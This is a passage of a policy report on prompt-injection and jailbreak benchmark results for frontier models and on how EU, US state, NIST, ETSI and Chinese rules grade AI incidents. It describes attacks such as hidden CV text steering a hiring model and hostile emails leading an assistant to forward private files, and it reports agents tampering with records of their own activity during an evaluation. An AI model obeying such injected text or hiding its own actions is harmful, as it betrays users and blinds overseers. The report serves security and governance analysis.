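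OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 of these attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is not directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% from 2025, which was the share of single attempts that succeeded. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 74% of the time.

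Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, did better still on a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The attacks may not have been exactly the same as OpenAI's.

PromptArmor, a security vendor, built a harder test by planting attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* has results for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

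| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | — | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | — | 91.4% |

Opus 5 beats GPT-6 Astra in one column and loses to it in the other. The loss is small enough to be chance, since PromptArmor gives margins of about four percentage points for both models. The gap between either model and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to favour attacks that succeed, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the rates.

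OpenAI's internal test gives a much lower attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses that attacker to train its models, so the test may resemble the attacks used in training. Gray Swan's attacks came from people outside the company, so they better indicate how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

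Attack success rates for the same model can also differ widely between products. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, it had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

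Safeguards made a bigger difference for a later browser agent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that they cut the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. A company that uses the model in its own software without these safeguards can't rely on the lower figure.

### When a test finds nothing

Some tests now record no successful attacks. Opus 5's browser agent, for example, resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) uses the case of Claude Code to explain why a zero is hard to interpret. Since August, Claude Code has by default replaced most requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger,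 who made the earlier ASCII smuggling report to Microsoft, then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

If *n* independent tests produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, because a rate that high would produce no successes about one time in twenty. For 720 tests, that limit is about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are much alike, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%.

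Neither limit is close to 60%. The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, and Rehberger's did not. His result shows that the 0.00% applied only to the firm's own scenarios. It doesn't show that most attacks on Claude Code succeed, since he reported on one attack that he had designed for it.

Test attacks can also lag behind real ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. A benchmark of crude commands to ignore earlier instructions would therefore make a model look safer than it is.

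### From a success rate to a likelihood

An attack's success rate in testing is only one part of its likelihood. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in a test, not the probability of a real breach.

Suppose a hostile email has a 1% chance of making the assistant forward a private file. A user who receives one such email a year has a 1% chance of losing a file that year. A finance director who receives 200 has about an 87% chance if the attempts are independent, and a somewhat lower chance if they are not, as with Opus 4.5. The model and the attack's success rate are the same for both people. A company with 10,000 users who each receive one hostile email would have 100 thefts on average, although each user's risk is only 1%.

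How often attackers try depends on what they could gain. A finance director's mailbox may be worth more to a thief than the competition's prize fund, while a student's may not be worth an afternoon's work. A company that runs the assistant could estimate the number of attempts from the hostile emails its filters catch, but that count would miss the ones that get through.

The deployment also affects how many successful attacks cause harm. If the user must approve every outgoing file and refuses nine out of ten improper requests, the finance director's 87% falls to about 18%. Most benchmarks omit such controls or test them separately. A three-week bounty from Gray Swan should help because it targets agents together with the software that surrounds them in production. Reflection, a co-sponsor, describes it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* as the largest and most realistic challenge of its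 kind.

OpenAI tested one control, a written policy telling the agent when to ask for approval, in office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra leaked data in 4.3% of the relevant tests without the policy and 4.5% with it, so the policy made no real difference to the kind of harm in case C. Unlike a fixed rule in the mail software, the policy works only if the model follows it.

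## How do governments grade these threats?

Most AI laws impose duties based on what a system is for, how powerful its model is or how much harm has occurred. They seldom grade attacks, whereas OWASP ranks classes such as prompt injection and companies rate individual flaws. The email that hijacks the assistant in case C could therefore have serious consequences under an AI law in one product and none in another.

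### Europe's tiers of use

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers mainly by use. It prohibits some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties for lower-risk ones, according to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

A system is high-risk if its provider, usually the company that develops it, intends it for a listed purpose in an area such as employment, education or law enforcement. Safety components of certain regulated products are high-risk too. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in the listed areas counts, so the email assistant would normally not be high-risk even if a school used it. But it would be high-risk if a provider sold it for sorting job applications. An applicant could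 then attack it with the same technique as in case B, by hiding white text in a CV that tells the model to recommend them.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The invented date in case D would be a matter of accuracy. Cases B and C fit the cybersecurity duty, under which a system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, output or performance. Case A fits least well, because the person who jailbreaks the assistant is its own user. The article lists data poisoning and several other attacks on models, but not prompt injection. It also sets no acceptable attack success rate, so a provider can't tell from the Act whether a rate of 2% or 10% on a hijacking benchmark is good enough.

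Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

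The amendments also narrowed the high-risk tier. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which excludes features that only assist the user or add convenience. The email assistant would not become high-risk just because it was built into a medical device.

### The jailbreak that can make a product illegal

The Act comes close to grading jailbreaks in one area. From 2 December 2026, the amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the provider did not intend this, the ban also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

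According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, those steps must take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A provider whose filter fails against a well-known prompt could therefore be selling a prohibited product. A provider is in a stronger position if an attacker has to retrain the model, although that is also classed as a jailbreak in MITRE's ATLAS.

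Case A could involve the same prompt, but the Act has no similar ban on systems that can write fake bank messages. The EU's legislators have in effect taken Microsoft's view that a jailbreak's severity depends on which restriction it bypasses.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

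- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone dies, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries.

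This definition can cover errors as well as attacks, so hallucination fits it better than it fits most security schemes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts misclassifications and large drops in accuracy as malfunctions. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, so a provider might argue that the doctor should have checked, but a busy doctor could be expected to trust the system.

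Case D would not qualify even if the assistant were high-risk, because nobody is injured and a lost contract is not the kind of property damage the European Commission means. Under the Commission's draft, the test is whether the damaged property can still serve its purpose, and the minimum loss is 5% of the purchase price.

Case C is closer, because forwarding a file of personal data could breach rules that protect a fundamental right. But the draft would require a report only if the breach significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. One file would not be enough, though thousands of emptied mailboxes might be. The phrase "large scale" is not in the Act's definition, and the draft does not apply it consistently, since its examples of indirect harm include one person refused a loan because of a wrong credit score.

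Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may require a report of case C anyway. It gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach, whether or not AI was involved, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

The amendments did not explicitly postpone the incident rules. But the rules apply only to high-risk systems, and no listed use makes a system high-risk until December 2027, so the duty probably will have no practical effect before then.

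### How developers set risk tiers for powerful models

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and the amendments did not change the August 2025 starting date for these duties. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whatever product the model is used in, its provider must test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

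The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. It gives developers a procedure for setting their own risk levels rather than a fixed scale. A company that signs it must define risk tiers, justify where risk stops being acceptable and describe the safeguards each tier needs. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Before releasing a model, the company identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

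The code requires companies to address four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A jailbreak matters when it removes a safeguard that made one of these risks acceptable. For example, a developer might decide that a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens is acceptable to release because its filters block dangerous answers. A universal jailbreak for biology would undermine that decision, and under the code, a large drop in the effectiveness of safeguards is grounds for reviewing the company's whole framework. A jailbreak that produces only fake bank messages would have little effect on any risk tier.

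Each company writes its own tiers, so two companies could put similar models at different levels. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives every signatory's unredacted framework and can compare them.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or if they reasonably suspect that it did, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but the single stolen file in case C probably would not.

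Companies must start tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong. The European Commission warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, this information may be scattered or overwritten. For a hijacking, the information would include the text the model read and the tools it called.

### One definition in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced models, and they define a reportable incident in almost identical words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

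- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of the model causes a death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

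A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

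None of the email assistant's four failures comes close to meeting the law's definition. Case C arguably meets part of it, since an agent that sends a private file to a stranger without oversight is doing something like theft, but the damage is far too small. A hijacked agent that injured one person might qualify as a loss of control, which has no minimum number of victims. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that obeys an outsider or only one that escapes control on its own.

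A jailbreak becomes reportable only when harm follows, however dangerous its output. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI would meet the definition only if somebody used its guidance for a chemical weapon.

California also excludes risks from information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere. Anthropic's CJS scale similarly gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do. But California only counts sources other than foundation models, the general kind of model that includes LLMs. So a developer cannot excuse its own model's output by pointing to a competitor with weaker safeguards, as it could on Anthropic's scale.

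Hallucination would almost never lead to a report. If a model's false medical advice killed 60 people, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but giving a false answer is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

| | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Reportable if it leads to one of the serious outcomes | Reportable if the model then does one of the three things and causes catastrophic harm |
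| Jailbreak | The same, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable | Reportable if, for example, the model helps with a weapon and catastrophic harm follows |
| Hallucination | Reportable if someone relies on the false output and a serious outcome follows | Practically never |
| Agent hijacking | Reportable if it leads to one of the serious outcomes | As for prompt injection, and perhaps also if loss of control injures anyone |

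The Hugging Face break-in is more likely to qualify for a report in California than any of the email cases. METR found that the agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, which could count as deceiving their developer. They did this during an evaluation, but the evaluation tested hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. The incident would then be reportable if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

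### When the clock starts

The states differ more on timing than on definitions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
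| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents. Legislators got both terms tightened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* therefore requires developers to report while the facts may still be uncertain, and lets them amend the report later. This is useful for hijackings, because an investigator may know that an agent caused an injury days before finding the text that hijacked it.

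Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Among other things, the auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, so they could catch a neglected safeguard before an incident occurs.

In all three states, only the company that trained the model has a duty to report. A company that builds the email assistant on someone else's model does not, although it would probably learn of case C first. The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that line, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the AI Act, and up to 7% for prohibited practices.

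### Voluntary guidance in the United States

US federal guidance deals with attacks more directly than the state laws do, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, starts from the goals in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, such as controlling access and recovering from attacks. It gives each goal a separate priority, on a three-level scale, for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

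The draft profile therefore ranks protective work and leaves each organisation to judge how severe the threats are. A company could use it to decide whether to restrict the email assistant's access before improving its logs, but not to decide whether case C is worse than case B.

CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. A month earlier, it had sought public evidence through a NIST request on how threats vary with an agent's tools, its model's capability and the place where it runs, how to assess a particular agent, and how to reverse unwanted actions. The request excludes ordinary chatbots and the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so case C is central to this work and case A is outside its scope.

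The request and CAISI's account of its public hijacking competition give standards writers some evidence about which attacks work, but neither sets severity levels. Gathering evidence first is arguably the right order, since severity levels set without it would be guesses.

### ETSI's requirements and China's framework

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), published by the European standards body ETSI, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from its design to the end of its life.

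If an AI system interacts with other systems, its developers and operators must assess the risk of the permissions they give it and grant only those it needs. In case C, this requirement means that an assistant sold only for summarising mail should not be able to send any. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises limiting what a fooled model can do.

ETSI classes each duty as a requirement or a recommendation, and does not rank threats by severity. This approach avoids having to estimate harm in advance, because an unneeded permission is a fault even if no attack ever exploits it. But the standard helps much less in cases A and D, where the assistant can cause harm without special permission.

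China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, covers all four cases more evenly. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its application, and wider effects on society. The inherent risks include unreliable output, which covers case D, and attacks on models, which probably include cases B and C. The application risks include fraud, which covers case A.

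The framework also proposes principles for grading risk, with five levels from low to extremely severe. The level depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The email assistant would get a higher grade in a hospital than in a small office, and a higher grade still if millions of people used it. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. It provides no formula for combining the three factors, which leaves considerable room for judgement.

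### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What it grades | Levels | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, tiers | Intended use | Prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties, few or no duties | Legislators write the lists; the provider classifies its system, and authorities can disagree | A ban or a set of duties, with fines |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Outcome | Serious or not, with deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider at first | A report and an investigation |
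| EU code of practice | A model's systemic risks | Tiers that each developer defines | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | More safeguards, or no release |
| California, New York and Illinois | Outcome and the model's conduct | Critical safety incident or not | The developer at first | A report, with fines for large developers that fail to make one |
| NIST's draft profile | Protective measures | Three priorities | NIST proposes; each organisation adapts | None |
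| CAISI's request for information | Nothing yet; it groups risks by source | None | — | Evidence for voluntary standards |
| China's framework | Systems, by setting, capability and scale of use | Five | Developers and authorities | Guidance |
| ETSI's standard | Duties | Requirement or recommendation | The developer, operator or an assessor | None, unless a law or contract requires compliance |

In both the EU and the three states, the company responsible for the system or model is the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. This is hard to avoid because the company has the logs, but it means a regulator may never hear of an incident that the company classified too leniently.

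### Harms too small to report

The largest gap is for harms that are frequent but individually small. Suppose a popular assistant gives false deadlines that cost each affected user $500. With two million victims, the losses would reach $1 billion, but California would still not require a report, because the losses came from many separate incidents and a false answer is not one of the three kinds of conduct. In the EU, an ordinary assistant is not high-risk, so its provider does not have to report the losses as serious incidents either.

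The European Commission says the focus on serious incidents filters out reports that need no action. Google's trouble with invalid AI-generated bug bounty reports supports this reasoning. A regulator with a small staff could miss a report of a dangerous agent hijacking among thousands about AI systems getting dates wrong.

California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might become dangerous and need further legislation. The exact threshold was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill would have set it at 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

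Other laws cover some of the smaller harms. Data protection law may apply to case C, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misled. But a person who loses $500 will rarely go to court, and may not know that anyone else has had the same problem.

The high thresholds also conflict with one of the purposes of reporting. The European Commission wants an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns, and such patterns often consist of events that aren't serious on their own. EchoLeak would not have met any of these definitions of an incident, because Microsoft knows of no attack that used it against a customer. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could have caused harm, but the AI Act doesn't require hazards to be reported. The code of practice is better in this respect, since developers who follow it should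 consider near misses when they assess risks.

Grading by scale, as China does, would give a widely used assistant more scrutiny even if each of its errors were minor. Governments could instead keep the high threshold for urgent reports and have large providers submit periodic totals of smaller incidents, such as confirmed hijackings and false answers that led to complaints. Totals would take less work than individual reports and could reveal a trend, but they would be comparable only if companies classified incidents in the same way, which they do not yet do.

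California must publish anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027. A summary could be almost empty even if thousands of people lost files or money that year in cases like C and D.
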